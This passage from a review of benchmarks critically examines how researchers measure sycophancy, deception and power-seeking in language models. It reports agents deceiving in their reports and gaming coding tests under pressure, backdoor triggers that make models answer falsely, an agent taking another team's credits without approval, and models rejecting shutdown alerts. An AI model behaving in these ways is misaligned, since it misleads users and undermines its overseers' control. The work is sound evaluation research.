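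Ye and colleagues give a more dramatic example of disagreement, in which SycEval ranks Gemini as the most sycophantic model and ELEPHANT ranks it as the least. The two rankings are not fully comparable, because SycEval tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, whereas the ELEPHANT results summarized by the market research firm EMARKETER are for Gemini 1.5 Flash. The SycEval scores were also close together, from 56.71% for ChatGPT to 62.47% for Gemini.

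GPT-4o scored lowest on SycEval and highest on ELEPHANT, which is some evidence that the two benchmarks rank models in opposite orders. However, SycEval covered only three model families, and two unrelated benchmarks would rank three families in exactly opposite orders one time in six by chance.

GPT-5 shows a similar contrast. Celebi and colleagues found that when a self-described expert asserted a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, GPT-5 adopted it only 4% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-4. Yet Ye and colleagues report that GPT-5 is still substantially sycophantic on ELEPHANT. This could mean that developers have trained models to resist factual pressure without making them less flattering in personal advice. But the two benchmarks use different scales, so the contrast is weak evidence for this on its own.

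More similar tests agree better, but the level of sycophancy still depends heavily on the setting. *Sycophancy as Material Failure under Pushback Loading* (Schessl, 2026) reports results for the three settings of SYCON-Bench. Models gave in at some point in 34% of conversations where the user argued about an opinion, 66% where the user relied on a false assumption, and 76% where the user pressed the model on a question that contained a stereotype.

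Model families rank in almost the same order in the two settings for which Schessl gives results by family. Anthropic's models gave in 16% of the time in debates and 55% with false assumptions, while Google's Gemma models gave in 63% and 80%. Only Llama and Qwen swap places among the five families, which gives a rank correlation of 0.9, although five families are very few and the debate setting included fewer models.

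Different judges could also report quite different results from the same conversations, even in a benchmark with a fixed definition. Two language models that graded a sample of the debates agreed closely on when a model had given in (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.88). For false assumptions, kappa was only 0.36.

### Agreement and praise inside a model

Correlations between scores can't show whether a model uses the same internal process for different kinds of sycophancy. Vennemeyer and colleagues tried to find out by studying three behaviors: repeating a user's false claim (sycophantic agreement), repeating a true claim (genuine agreement), and praising the user.

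The researchers used arithmetic problems and simple facts, such as which country a city is in. For each problem, they separately varied whether the user's claim was true and whether the reply contained praise. They kept only questions the model could answer correctly without a user's suggestion, so that they would not mistake ignorance for sycophancy.

Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, called activations, as it processes text. For each behavior at each layer, the researchers averaged the activations for replies that showed the behavior and subtracted the average for replies that did not. Each result is a direction in the space of possible activations.

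In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). The similarity fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose moderately from layer 30. The direction for praise had a similarity below 0.2 with both kinds of agreement in every layer. The model therefore represents agreement with a true claim differently from agreement with a false one, even though the replies can look the same.

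A model could have separate directions for the three behaviors without using them separately. The researchers therefore also "steered" the models by adding one of the directions to their activations as they generated a reply. If all three behaviors depended on one process, steering one behavior should change the other two.

Steering sycophantic agreement in Qwen3-30B changed its rate by an average of 16.6 percentage points across layers, while the more affected of the other two behaviors changed by 1.0. Results were similar in Qwen3-4B (10.4 and 1.5 points) and Llama-3.1-8B (7.1 and 0.6). Steering was less selective for praise in Llama, where it changed the rate of praise by 38.8 points and that of another behavior by 7.9.

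The results were weaker on more realistic material. On questions about common misconceptions, steering sycophantic agreement changed that behavior 4.5 times as much as the other behaviors. On SYCON-Bench, steering sycophantic agreement made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier, compared with 0.02 turns for steering genuine agreement. But the two kinds of steering had similar effects on how often the model switched sides (0.14 and 0.10).

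The evidence on praise is the most limited. The researchers themselves inserted the praise into replies, and neither of the realistic benchmarks tests for praise, so nobody knows whether the direction they found captures the flattery that models produce unprompted. They also studied only linear directions and left out emotional validation and the other behaviors that ELEPHANT measures.

Agreement and praise could be related across models even if they were perfectly separate inside each one, because a company that trains its model to please users might increase both. The experiment shows that developers could reduce one without reducing the other, but not how often this happens in practice.

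### Human judgments of sycophancy

In its ordinary sense, sycophancy involves trying to win someone's approval, but few researchers ask people whether a reply seems sycophantic. None of the measures reviewed in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* used such judgments. One reviewed study used crowdworkers, but only to assess the model's overall performance. The review recommends that researchers who don't measure human perception use a more modest term, such as "agreeableness bias".

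Several newer studies compare their automated graders with people. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' grader matched the majority human label on 92% of 299 examples, although three of the paper's authors supplied those labels. In the SycEval audit, the grader agreed with four annotators about as well as they agreed with one another. These checks show that a grader can apply a given definition, but not that ordinary users would call the same replies sycophantic.

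Ye and colleagues asked 106 experts to rate 24 descriptions of model behavior from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Changing from a correct to an incorrect answer after pushback received the highest average rating. Unwarranted praise averaged 1.74, and deferential language averaged 0.21.

Although 94.3% of the experts agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem, they often disagreed about what it is. The intraclass correlation for a single expert was 0.184, so only about 18% of the variation in individual ratings came from differences between the behaviors. For the average of all 106 experts, it was 0.960, because averaging over so many people removes most individual disagreement. A benchmark based on a large panel's average could therefore be quite stable, while benchmarks based on a single research team's definition could vary widely from team to team.

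The single-expert figure may exaggerate disagreement about the concept because it also reflects some experts' tendency to give higher ratings than others. The experts rated short descriptions and might have agreed more about actual replies.

According to Ye and colleagues, a study by Rehani and colleagues found that users' perceptions of sycophancy separated into uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement, and that people viewed some of these more negatively than others. An automated grader could therefore give an enthusiastic reply and a servile one the same score, even if they affect users very differently.

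### One trait or several

The low agreement between tests could mean that researchers are measuring one trait badly, or that they have given several traits the same name. Some of the evidence clearly points to bad measurement. Moving one instruction or naming an answer changed the results of SycEval, and a different style of challenge reversed the order of two models. All of these tests measured the same narrow behavior, changing a factual answer under pressure, so a difference between traits can't explain their disagreement.

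Other results are hard to explain if sycophancy is a single trait. With the same models and grader, scores for validating users' feelings rose sharply between the base model and the end of SFT, while the tendency to accept users' premises hardly changed. Vennemeyer and colleagues could change models' agreement with users with almost no effect on their praise. Users also seem to distinguish several kinds of sycophancy.

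There is also some evidence of a common factor. *Don't Blame The Preferences* used the internal direction found with the multiple-choice opinion test to steer free-form replies to 20 users with mistaken beliefs. A judge's sycophancy ratings rose by 26.5 points on a 100-point scale for SmolLM3 and 20.2 for Tülu 3, but by only 0.8 for OLMo 3. So the opinion test measures something that also affects longer replies, at least in two of the three models.

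Vennemeyer and colleagues respond to results like this by noting that a direction calculated from a mixture of behaviors will overlap with the direction for each of them, so steering along it can change several separate behaviors at once. Successful steering of "sycophancy" in general is therefore only weak evidence that sycophancy is a single trait.

Sycophancy tests probably disagree for two reasons, depending on which tests are compared. Praise, emotional validation and agreement with false claims are probably different traits, and a model's score on one is a poor guide to its scores on the others. Tests of factual agreement are supposed to measure the same trait, so when they disagree with each other, poor measurement is the more likely reason.

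A stronger test would need several independently written versions of each measure, all run on the same models. If different tests of praise agreed with one another but not with tests of factual agreement, that would suggest sycophancy is several traits rather than one. If the tests of praise disagreed with one another just as much as with the tests of factual agreement, researchers would first need a more reliable way to measure praise. Existing comparisons mostly use one benchmark per behavior, so differences in their results could come from the traits or from the particular tests.

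## Measures of deception in language models

Deception is harder to score than sycophancy in one respect, because whether a reply counts as deceptive can depend on facts about the model and the listener that the text doesn't show. Researchers have to decide whether a false statement is enough, and whether the model must believe the statement is false, have a goal, or actually mislead someone.

Suppose a hotel uses a model to answer guests' questions. The hotel instructs the model to increase bookings and gives it a fact sheet, which states that the pool is closed until June. A guest who plans to visit in May asks if she can use the pool, and the model replies that it is open every day. She has already seen a closure notice, so she doesn't believe the reply.

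Researchers then give the model the same fact sheet and ask directly whether the pool is open in May, and it answers no. In a second check, they delete the instruction to increase bookings, and the model tells guests the pool is open just as often as before.

| Rule | What decides the case | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | The pool is closed | Deceptive |
| Contrary belief | The model answered the plain question correctly | Deceptive |
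| Goal | The false answer was just as common without the instruction to increase bookings | Not deceptive |
| Misled listener | The guest didn't believe the reply | Not deceptive |

If the model had written that guests love the heated pool, and she had not seen the notice, the first and last verdicts would be reversed. The sentence is true, but she would probably expect to be able to swim there.

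Published definitions combine these rules differently. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, count as deception any output that systematically induces or maintains false beliefs, with or without intent. That includes hallucinated citations and can include sycophantic agreement. Wu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, require that the model deliberately try to create or maintain a belief it considers false. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DECEPEVAL*, require goal-directed behavior that misrepresents the actual situation.

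### Five metrics and 60 dialogues

*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) scored the same conversations with five metrics. In each conversation, one language model tried to persuade another or bargain with it, and the second model had no reason to expect deception. The four tasks were selling a house viewing, giving nutrition advice, raising money for a charity, and dividing up books, hats and balls.

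In the first three tasks, the speaker knew whether each of five facts was true, such as whether the house had a garage. A separate model, which also knew the facts, acted as judge. The metrics were:

- *Deception count*: the share of the speaker's statements that the judge considers intended to deceive.
- *Deception rating*: the judge's average rating of the statements, from 1 (not deceptive) to 5.
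- *Falsehood count*: the share of statements that, according to the judge, give deliberately false information.
- *Deceptive regret*: how much the listener's beliefs change per statement, in any direction.
- *Belief misalignment*: how much further from the truth the listener is at the end than at the start, per statement.

Belief misalignment has the formula

R = (Σ|φ_i − b_i,end| − Σ|φ_i − b_i,start|) / n

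where φ_i is 1 if fact i is true and 0 if it is false, b_i is the listener's belief about that fact, and n is the number of statements the speaker makes. A language model supplies the listener's beliefs.

In one example, a buyer first believes that a house has all five features, when it has only three. An honest seller corrects both errors in three statements, which gives a misalignment of (0 − 2)/3, or about −0.67. Deceptive regret for the same conversation is 2.0, near the top of its usual range, because it counts large changes in the buyer's beliefs even when they are honest corrections.

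To compare the metrics with human judgment, Abdulhai and colleagues had 20 annotators rate 60 of the dialogues (15 per task) from 1 to 5. They report one correlation per metric for all four tasks combined, so their results don't show whether the metrics rank in the same order within each task. The intervals below count each dialogue once.

| Metric | Correlation with human ratings | 95% interval |
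|---|---|---|
| Belief misalignment | 0.788 | 0.67 to 0.87 |
| Deceptive regret | 0.738 | 0.60 to 0.84 |
| Deception count | 0.672 | 0.50 to 0.79 |
| Falsehood count | 0.609 | 0.42 to 0.75 |
| Deception rating | 0.584 | 0.39 to 0.73 |

Belief misalignment probably matches human ratings better than the deception rating does. Its lead over deceptive regret is much less certain. With 60 dialogues, the gap between 0.788 and 0.738 would be statistically significant only if the two metrics correlated with each other at about 0.95 or more. Oddly, deceptive regret, which ignores the direction of a change in belief, also did better than asking a judge directly about deception.

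Abdulhai and colleagues' examples raise doubts about what belief misalignment measures. In one conversation, the charity has no team of employees and volunteers and has not yet helped 100 children. The charity worker avoids both subjects and talks about a planned community kitchen in Kenya, and the donor decides to give $1.50 of a possible $2. No single statement is a lie, so the deception count is zero, but belief misalignment is 0.25. The researchers present this as a case where their metric detects deception by omission.

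But the donor already held both false beliefs at the start, so they add nothing to the score. The 0.25 comes entirely from two new errors. By the end, the donor wrongly believes that the charity has high administrative costs and no longer believes in the kitchen, which the worker had repeatedly described truthfully. Neither error would help anyone raise money. In the nutrition example, half of the score comes from a patient who ends up rejecting the nutritionist's true claim that exercise boosts energy. Abdulhai and colleagues accept that a confused listener could distort the metric. They say that their rational listener avoids this problem, but it did not do so in these two conversations.

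A simple check is to tell a model to lie and see whether its score rises. Across eight models and four tasks, the score rose in 19 of 32 cases after an instruction to lie, and in 20 of 31 after an instruction to be honest. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that safety training overrides the instruction to lie, and that models told to be honest overcompensate with disclaimers. Many of the changes are also small enough to be noise. But a metric that responds about equally to both instructions is hard to interpret as a measure of deception, at least with these fairly old models, which included GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1.

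The headline rates also need care because they appear to come from different measures. The claim that models deceive in about 26% of turns by default matches the average deception count. The 43% given for models trained on human feedback appears to be an average belief misalignment score, which isn't a proportion. The researchers rescaled these scores to run from 0 to 1. Raw scores in the house task generally run from −1 to 0.5, so if the rescaling is linear, a buyer who ends up no better or worse informed would score about 0.67. The average score in that task was 0.42, which would mean the typical buyer finished closer to the truth.

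### Omission and misleading truths

Despite these problems, measuring the listener's beliefs can detect deception that counting lies misses. In a sample conversation that Abdulhai and colleagues generated with GPT-4o mini, a support agent answers a customer's question about a touchscreen by praising the laptop's "responsive panel". The deception count is again zero, even though the customer ends up believing that the laptop has a touchscreen, a long battery life and a low weight, none of which it has.

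Few deception benchmarks test whether a model misleads without saying anything false. Shi and colleagues classified 50 benchmarks by how the deception works. All 50 test fabrication, meaning false content. Only nine test omission, and three touch on pragmatic distortion, in which true statements mislead through framing or emphasis, but none makes it the main focus. Shi and colleagues explain that testing omission requires designers to specify what the model should have said, and testing distortion requires them to judge what a reader would infer.

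Factual claims about the world account for 42% of the benchmarks, largely because research on hallucination is older. About three quarters of all the benchmarks test deception of users, 16% test deception of evaluators, and 6% test deception of developers or the training process.

These figures depend on Shi and colleagues' broad definition of deception, because a researcher who requires intent would exclude most hallucination benchmarks. Even if two fabrication benchmarks ranked every model identically, both could fail to detect a model that misleads people without lying.

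### DecepEval and its ranking reversals

DecepEval, the benchmark by Xu and colleagues, tests agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. It has 1,532 tasks in 28 professional scenarios, from clinical trials to aviation safety, and every task comes in two versions. The neutral version contains routine requirements. The induced version adds one of four conditions and keeps the facts, files and tools the same:

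- *Pressure*: an editor warns that a missed deadline means failure and possible replacement.
- *Incentive*: the agent can gain a reward or a better ranking.
- *Opportunity*: the system checks only that the attachments are complete.
- *Conflict*: the agent has to deal with competing demands, such as a department that wants its original conclusion preserved despite new evidence.

The tasks fall into three groups. In tool use, the agent has to report what its tools did, including failures. In coding, it could exploit the tests instead of solving the problem. In long-horizon tasks, it has to keep its account of the work accurate as new facts arrive. A judge model, Claude Fable 5, labels each run as deceptive or not. Its labels matched the combined verdict of five human annotators in 97 of 100 sampled runs.

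The table shows the percentage of runs the judge labeled deceptive, first in the neutral and then in the induced version.

| Model | Tool use | Coding | Long-horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 19.1 to 78.4 | 7.2 to 43.5 | 50.5 to 98.5 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 23.8 to 80.6 | 4.3 to 21.9 | 21.7 to 99.5 |
| GPT 5.6-Terra | 4.5 to 45.5 | 11.1 to 27.3 | 5.5 to 84.7 |
| GPT 5.6-Sol | 2.2 to 36.8 | 1.6 to 31.7 | 1.5 to 47.8 |
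| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.1 to 66.6 | 13.2 to 28.0 | 54.7 to 97.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11.1 to 36.2 | 22.2 to 68.1 | 53.1 to 78.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.3 to 36.0 | 20.4 to 64.4 | 58.3 to 83.3 |
| Grok 4.5 | 6.0 to 54.8 | 4.9 to 40.1 | 3.1 to 99.6 |
| GLM 5.3-Flash | 4.9 to 27.1 | 2.2 to 10.7 | 33.1 to 94.0 |
| Average | 9.8 to 51.3 | 9.7 to 37.3 | 31.3 to 87.0 |

Xu and colleagues write that long-horizon deception increased "by 55.73%". The rate rose by 55.73 percentage points, from 31.28% to 87.01%, so it nearly tripled.

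Inducements raised the deception rate in all 27 comparisons, which covered three task families. The ranking of models was much less consistent across families. With inducements, DeepSeek V4-Pro deceived far more often than Claude Sonnet 5 in tool use (81% against 36%) and far less often in coding (22% against 68%). Across the nine models, the rank correlation between induced rates is −0.13 for tool use and coding, 0.67 for tool use and long-horizon tasks, and −0.30 for coding and long-horizon tasks. Nine models are too few for precise correlations, but a single ranking of models by "deceptiveness" would clearly hide large differences between task families.

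The coding tasks may measure something other than deception, since whether an agent that games a test has also deceived someone depends on what it then reports. These tasks also complicate the comparison between professions. Of ten application categories, software engineering had the lowest induced rate, at 37.2%, and medicine had the highest, at 74.3%. But the software figure is practically the same as the average for the coding tasks, so it probably reflects the type of task as much as the profession.

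Models also rank differently on the neutral and induced versions of the same tasks. The rank correlation between the two versions is 0.48 for tool use, 0.63 for coding and −0.10 for long-horizon tasks. On the long-horizon tasks, Grok 4.5 had the second-lowest neutral rate, at 3%, and the highest induced rate, at nearly 100%. Its exact induced rank is not very informative, because four models were above 97%, but the increase in its rate is far too large to be noise.

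The neutral versions help distinguish deception from error. An agent that loses track of an update in a long task will file a false report without meaning to mislead. Such errors may account for some of the 31% average neutral rate. They would explain the increase only if the inducements also made agents more forgetful, which seems unlikely for an increase of this size.

Adding inducements to deceive can make a model deceive less. In tool-use tasks, going from one inducing condition to all four lowered Claude Opus 5's deception rate from 58.7% to 19.3% and raised its rate of explicit refusal from 24.2% to 57.0%. Xu and colleagues think the combined conditions made the manipulation obvious. A team that had written only such heavy-handed scenarios would have concluded that the model was fairly honest.

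DecepEval's unanimous result on inducements would be stronger evidence if independent teams had produced it. One team wrote the definition, the task templates and the judge's instructions, so the 27 comparisons share most of the choices that a many-designs study would vary.

### Inferring deception without an incentive

Wu and colleagues tested whether 16 models deceive when the prompt gives them no reason to, using puzzles about who can contact whom. Each prompt lists the direct contacts in random order, with the rule that contact passes along a chain but not backwards. The model answers whether the first person can reach the last. The chain is complete in some puzzles and missing one link in others.

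With no incentive to vary, they infer deception from two patterns in the answers. Leaving aside a correction for models that simply prefer the word "yes", the *deceptive intention score* is

ρ = log(share of complete chains answered correctly / share of broken chains answered correctly)

A model that guesses at random should do equally well on both kinds, so its score should be near zero. A positive score means the model tends to invent links, and a negative score means it tends to ignore links that exist.

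To calculate the *deceptive behavior score*, the researchers ask about a long broken chain, then ask in the same conversation about a shorter stretch that crosses the same gap. The score is the share of cases in which the model gets the longer question wrong and the shorter one right. Wu and colleagues treat the answer to the shorter question as the model's belief, citing psychological work in which simple questions were more likely to reveal what people really think. A model that is sincerely mistaken about the missing link should get both questions wrong.

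They concede that neither score establishes deception by itself. A systematic hallucination could produce a high intention score, and a model that can't solve long puzzles could get a high behavior score. They argue that each score rules out the innocent explanation for the other, so high values on both are strong evidence of deception.

Both scores rose with the length of the chain for most models, and the two scores had a rank correlation above 0.69 across models. Stronger models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro began to show the behavior when the puzzle had 20 people, while the weaker phi-4 began at five.

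The two scores don't rule out biased guessing, though. Suppose a model solves every short puzzle but can't follow long chains, and answers 90% of the long ones as if the chain were complete. It gets 90% of the complete chains and 10% of the broken ones right, so its intention score is log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, and its behavior score is 0.9. Both scores are very high, even though the model doesn't know the answers to the long puzzles and so can't be hiding them. The correction for "yes" makes no difference, because the model is biased toward concluding that the chain is complete, whichever word expresses that.

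Biased guessing would also explain why both scores rise with difficulty and why weaker models show the pattern earlier. Wu and colleagues have good evidence that models make lopsided errors on hard puzzles and contradict themselves on easier ones, but much weaker evidence that the models have a hidden objective.

Xu and colleagues have the opposite difficulty, because they supplied their agents' motive for reporting falsely. The agents have the relevant facts, so a false report is less likely to be a failure of reasoning.

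### Beliefs as a baseline

Ren and colleagues published the MASK benchmark in 2025 to separate honesty from accuracy. They first ask a model neutral questions about a fact and treat the answer as its belief. They then ask about the same fact in a prompt that pressures the model to say something else. The model is accurate if its belief matches the truth, and honest if its statement under pressure matches its belief. If a hotel's model told guests that the pool was open because it mistakenly believed so, it would be inaccurate but honest.

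This prevents researchers from counting ignorance as lying, as long as the neutral answer is the model's belief. Wu and colleagues criticize another benchmark, DeceptionBench by Ji and colleagues, for assuming that answers to neutral prompts are honest. Their criticism would also apply to MASK, although their results are weak evidence that models lie in response to neutral prompts.

Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) test elicited beliefs more directly in *Confidently Deceptive*. They had three open models answer questions from MASK, from ThoughtCrime (a set of ethically charged choices) and from a different benchmark also called DeceptionBench. With each answer, the model reported its *belief*, meaning how likely the answer was to be correct, and its *commitment*, meaning how firmly it could defend the answer. A monitor model read the reasoning, the answer and the correct answer, but not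 these two reports, and judged whether the response was meant to mislead.

When the researchers asked for false answers, the models' reported belief in the deceptive answers was very low, between 0.05 and 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. Belief was also very low on MASK. Commitment was higher, and telling the models to sound as certain as possible raised it further but hardly changed belief. For example, Qwen3-32B's average commitment rose from 0.44 to 0.85, while its belief fell from 0.07 to 0.05.

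The difference between belief and commitment could matter to users. When annotators compared two deceptive answers to the same prompt, in 78% of cases they said they would be more likely to follow the one with higher commitment.

Even when they were not asked to lie, Qwen and GLM-4.7-Flash reported lower belief in answers that the monitor had flagged, so the request alone does not explain the low belief. When the researchers showed the models their own answers in a fresh conversation without the original instructions, average belief was 0.16 to 0.56 for flagged answers and 0.77 to 0.81 for the rest.

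Reported belief can help detect deception. On MASK, if one flagged and one unflagged answer were picked at random, Qwen's reported belief would be lower for the flagged one about 86% of the time, and GLM's about 83%. But the monitor rarely flags correct answers, so part of this success may come from the models' ability to distinguish wrong answers from correct ones. A stricter test would compare deceptive answers only with honest mistakes.

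Backdoored models pose the most serious problem for belief elicitation. Other researchers had trained these models to answer factual questions falsely whenever the prompt contained an irrelevant trigger, such as a woman's name. The average reported belief in the false answers was 0.87 for one version of Qwen and 0.84 for one version of Gemma. For that Qwen model, reported belief separated false answers from true ones no better than chance.

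Asad and colleagues say that these models behave as though they believe the false answers, but the models answer correctly when the trigger is absent. MASK's method would record the correct answer as the belief and the triggered answer as a lie, while asking the model about its belief alongside the triggered answer would suggest a sincere mistake. Asking more neutral questions would not show which interpretation is right, because none would contain the trigger. There may be no single answer to what the model believes in such cases.

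Elicited beliefs can filter out many false answers that come from ordinary ignorance, and in the untampered models they mostly matched the assumptions of MASK's method. They are less reliable for proving whether a particular answer was a lie, because training can change a model's reports about its own answers.

The same experiment shows how much the choice of scenarios matters when the models and monitor stay the same. The table gives the share of responses the monitor flagged under a neutral prompt and under an instruction to state a plain falsehood.

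| Model | ThoughtCrime | DeceptionBench | MASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0%, 89% | 47%, 98% | 27%, 67% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0%, 99% | 11%, 68% | 8%, 73% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 1%, 93% | 57%, 90% | 22%, 82% |

With a neutral prompt, GLM's deception rate is 1%, 57% or 22%, depending on the benchmark. GPT-OSS has the lowest rate on both benchmarks where the neutral prompt produces much deception, so the rankings agree to some extent. When the prompt asks for a falsehood, a different model has the highest rate on each benchmark. Three models are too few for a general estimate of convergent validity, but a claim such as "this model deceives in half of cases" would mean little unless it specified the scenarios.

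### Role-play and instruction-following

Many of these tests give a model a role and a reason to lie. An obvious objection is that researchers are scoring obedience or acting as deception. An actor who says false things on stage deceives nobody, and the same may be true of a model that says false things to a fictional house buyer.

The ThoughtCrime results support the objection. The monitor flagged almost nothing until the researchers asked for false answers, and then it flagged most responses. Those high rates show that the models can lie and will do so on request, but not that they tend to lie. Abdulhai and colleagues likewise told models to "lie to the buyer" in one condition, and people would expect some bluffing in their bargaining game.

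Low reported belief in a statement helps distinguish lies from mistakes, but it doesn't answer the objection that the model may be performing, because actors don't believe their lines either.

One way to answer the objection that models lie because they are told to is to remove the instruction to lie. Asad and colleagues still found deception in 8% to 57% of responses to neutral prompts on DeceptionBench and MASK. However, the scenarios contain roles and pressures, so this only partly answers the objection. Wu and colleagues also removed the role and the motive, but then had to infer deception from errors in puzzles.

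Another reply to the critic is to score deception more strictly. Asad and colleagues' monitor flags a response only if it attempts to mislead someone or helps with such an attempt. It doesn't flag open demonstrations of deception or responses that merely follow a bad instruction. Human annotators mostly agreed with its labels. However, the monitor still flags deception caused by an instruction, which is the case the critic is concerned about.

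Shi and colleagues would say that what caused an output doesn't affect whether it is deceptive. A guest who books a room because of a false claim about the pool is misled even if the model was only playing an eager receptionist. This is a good reason to count such replies when studying whether customers can trust a deployed model, but a weaker one when studying whether the model has deceptive aims of its own.

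DecepEval also gives reason to doubt that the role fully explains the deception. Every task leaves the agent an honest option, such as reporting the failure or passing the case to a human, and models given the same inducements behave very differently. In the induced long-horizon tasks, GPT 5.6-Sol deceived in 48% of runs, while six other models did so in more than 84%. If some models can play the role without lying, something else must also affect whether they deceive, and perhaps GPT 5.6-Sol was better at recognizing a test.

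The role-play objection is strongest against deception rates obtained by asking models to lie, and much weaker against differences between models in scenarios that never ask for lies. A direct test would keep the role and the incentive fixed and vary only whether the model has reason to think a real person will rely on its answer. If deception fell sharply when the person seemed real, role-play would explain much of the deception these benchmarks record.

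## Measures of power-seeking in language models

Researchers usually define power-seeking relative to a task. Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), in *SysAdmin*, count a model as seeking power if it tries to acquire resources, evade oversight or resist termination beyond what its task requires. They took this definition from Pan and colleagues, who published the MACHIAVELLI benchmark in 2023. Researchers who apply it have to decide what the task requires, and they can disagree about that.

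### Questions, games and agent tasks

The 2022 collection by Perez and colleagues, which includes the opinion test for sycophancy, also has two-option questions about wanting power. MACHIAVELLI uses text games in which a model chooses what a character does next.

More recent benchmarks give the model a computer to operate. In SysAdmin, the model administers a Linux machine, and a second model reads the log for signs of power-seeking. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) gives the model an official way to do a job and a tempting shortcut. A program then checks the machine's state to see whether the model took the shortcut.

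The first two items in the table are invented illustrations.

| Measure | Sample item | What counts as power-seeking |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire (Perez and colleagues) | "Would you accept control of a company's budget? (A) Yes (B) No" | Answering A |
| Text game (MACHIAVELLI) | A royal adviser finds a letter that could ruin a rival, and can burn it or keep it | Choosing the action that gives the character more power |
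| Agent task (SysAdmin) | Create a user named "auditor" who can only read the system logs | The model also gives itself full administrator rights |
| Agent task (Instrumental Choices) | Keep a cloud service running at full speed despite a budget shortfall | The model takes credits from another team without the finance department's approval |

A limited search found no results for current models on the questionnaire or the games, so the evidence on newer models comes from agent tasks. Rates were low on both agent benchmarks.

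Azarm and colleagues gave seven models 400 tasks each. The judge flagged 51 of the 2,800 tasks, and human reviewers upheld 40 of these flags (1.4% of all tasks). After correction for mistaken flags, the rate was 5.56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and between 0 and 1.54% for the other six models.

Gemini's rate is probably too high. The model could see a queue of upcoming tasks and sometimes started the next one without being asked, which Azarm and colleagues consider closer to hallucination than to a strategy. Their correction also subtracts just under half a percentage point from the rate of every model that had any flags, but the mistaken flags may not have been spread evenly. Gemini had about 24 of the 51 flags, and if all 11 mistaken ones were among them, its rate would be only 3.3%.

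The overall rate could also be too low. The reviewers checked only some of the 2,749 unflagged tasks, found no errors, and assumed there were none in the rest. If the judge missed power-seeking in 1% of the unflagged tasks, there would be about 27 cases beyond the 40.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%). Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none. But the 5.1% combines very different conditions. The counts below are calculated from the published differences between conditions.

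| Condition | Runs with the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open (four versions) | 17 of 840 (2.0%) |
| Rules vague | 14 of 210 (6.7%) |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 of 210 (8.1%) |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 of 210 (0.5%) |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 of 210 (17.6%) |

The rules permitted the shortcut in 18 of the 86 cases, so it is hard to call the behavior a violation in those cases. Of the four versions in the first row, one had critical stakes and one had an existential threat, and neither raised the rate. Blocking the official route had a large effect. In that condition, GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would sort it out later, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished.

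The highest rate therefore comes from the condition in which the model could not finish the task without the shortcut. Taking the shortcut broke an explicit rule, but it's debatable whether the model acquired more than the task required. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues use the label "instrumental behavior" for the action alone, whatever its cause, and they include some shortcuts that may not be power-seeking.

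One classification decision can change a model's score even more. During the SysAdmin runs, Azarm and colleagues sent the model a security alert that contained a code from its original instructions and told it to abandon its work. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70% of these alerts, and GPT-5.2 refused to comply in about 40% of runs. Azarm and colleagues scored this as "resistance to goal modification" and left it out of the power-seeking rates, even though their list of power-seeking indicators includes resisting shutdown or oversight. As a result, Claude Opus 4.6 has a power-seeking rate of about 1%, but another team could have used the same transcripts to report that it usually resists orders to stop.

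There is a good argument for excluding the refusals. Claude called the alerts social engineering because they arrived as user messages, and the researchers could not send it a system message mid-conversation. An administrator who stopped work for anyone who quoted a code would be a security risk.

### Stated preferences and actions

The limited search also found no study that gave the same models both a power-seeking questionnaire and a behavioral task. The studies it found therefore can't show whether models that express a desire for power in their questionnaire answers also take more power in behavioral tasks.

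Studies of other preferences suggest caution in predicting a model's behavior from its measured preferences. *SameFact* (2026) presented the same safety facts to six models in several forms. The models' judgments correlated at 0.817 with their decisions at a checkpoint, but at only 0.470 with the first action they took when they could choose freely. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), preferences measured in dedicated tests did not consistently account for what models did in strategic games. The literature review in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports that models often endorse one position and act on another, but that in one study their preferences predicted the donation advice they gave and which requests they refused.

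*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) required 20 models to carry out the tasks they chose, which reduced the gap between what models say and what they do. The models chose the short version of a task more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative. A similar test of power-seeking could let a model choose its permissions for a job and then require it to do the job with those permissions.

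### Multiple-choice and open-ended answers

A questionnaire score also depends on the answer format. The shift of 5 to 20 percentage points that *Are You Sure You're Sure?* cites comes from an experiment in Gringras's *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026). Gringras wrote multiple-choice and open-ended versions of 220 questions and put them to five models. Each model answered every version twice, once directly and once through a setup that combined three separate answers, for a total of 4,400 responses. The table shows the percentage of safe or correct answers.

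| Benchmark | Questions | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting sycophancy | 70 | 33.7 | 53.3 | +19.6 |
| Avoiding social bias | 60 | 94.3 | 99.2 | +4.8 |
| Truthfulness | 30 | 79.3 | 85.0 | +5.7 |
| Facts about AI | 10 | 77.0 | 76.0 | −1.0 |
| General knowledge | 50 | 85.4 | 76.2 | −9.2 |

The models therefore looked safer with open-ended questions on all three safety benchmarks, but less knowledgeable on the general knowledge test.

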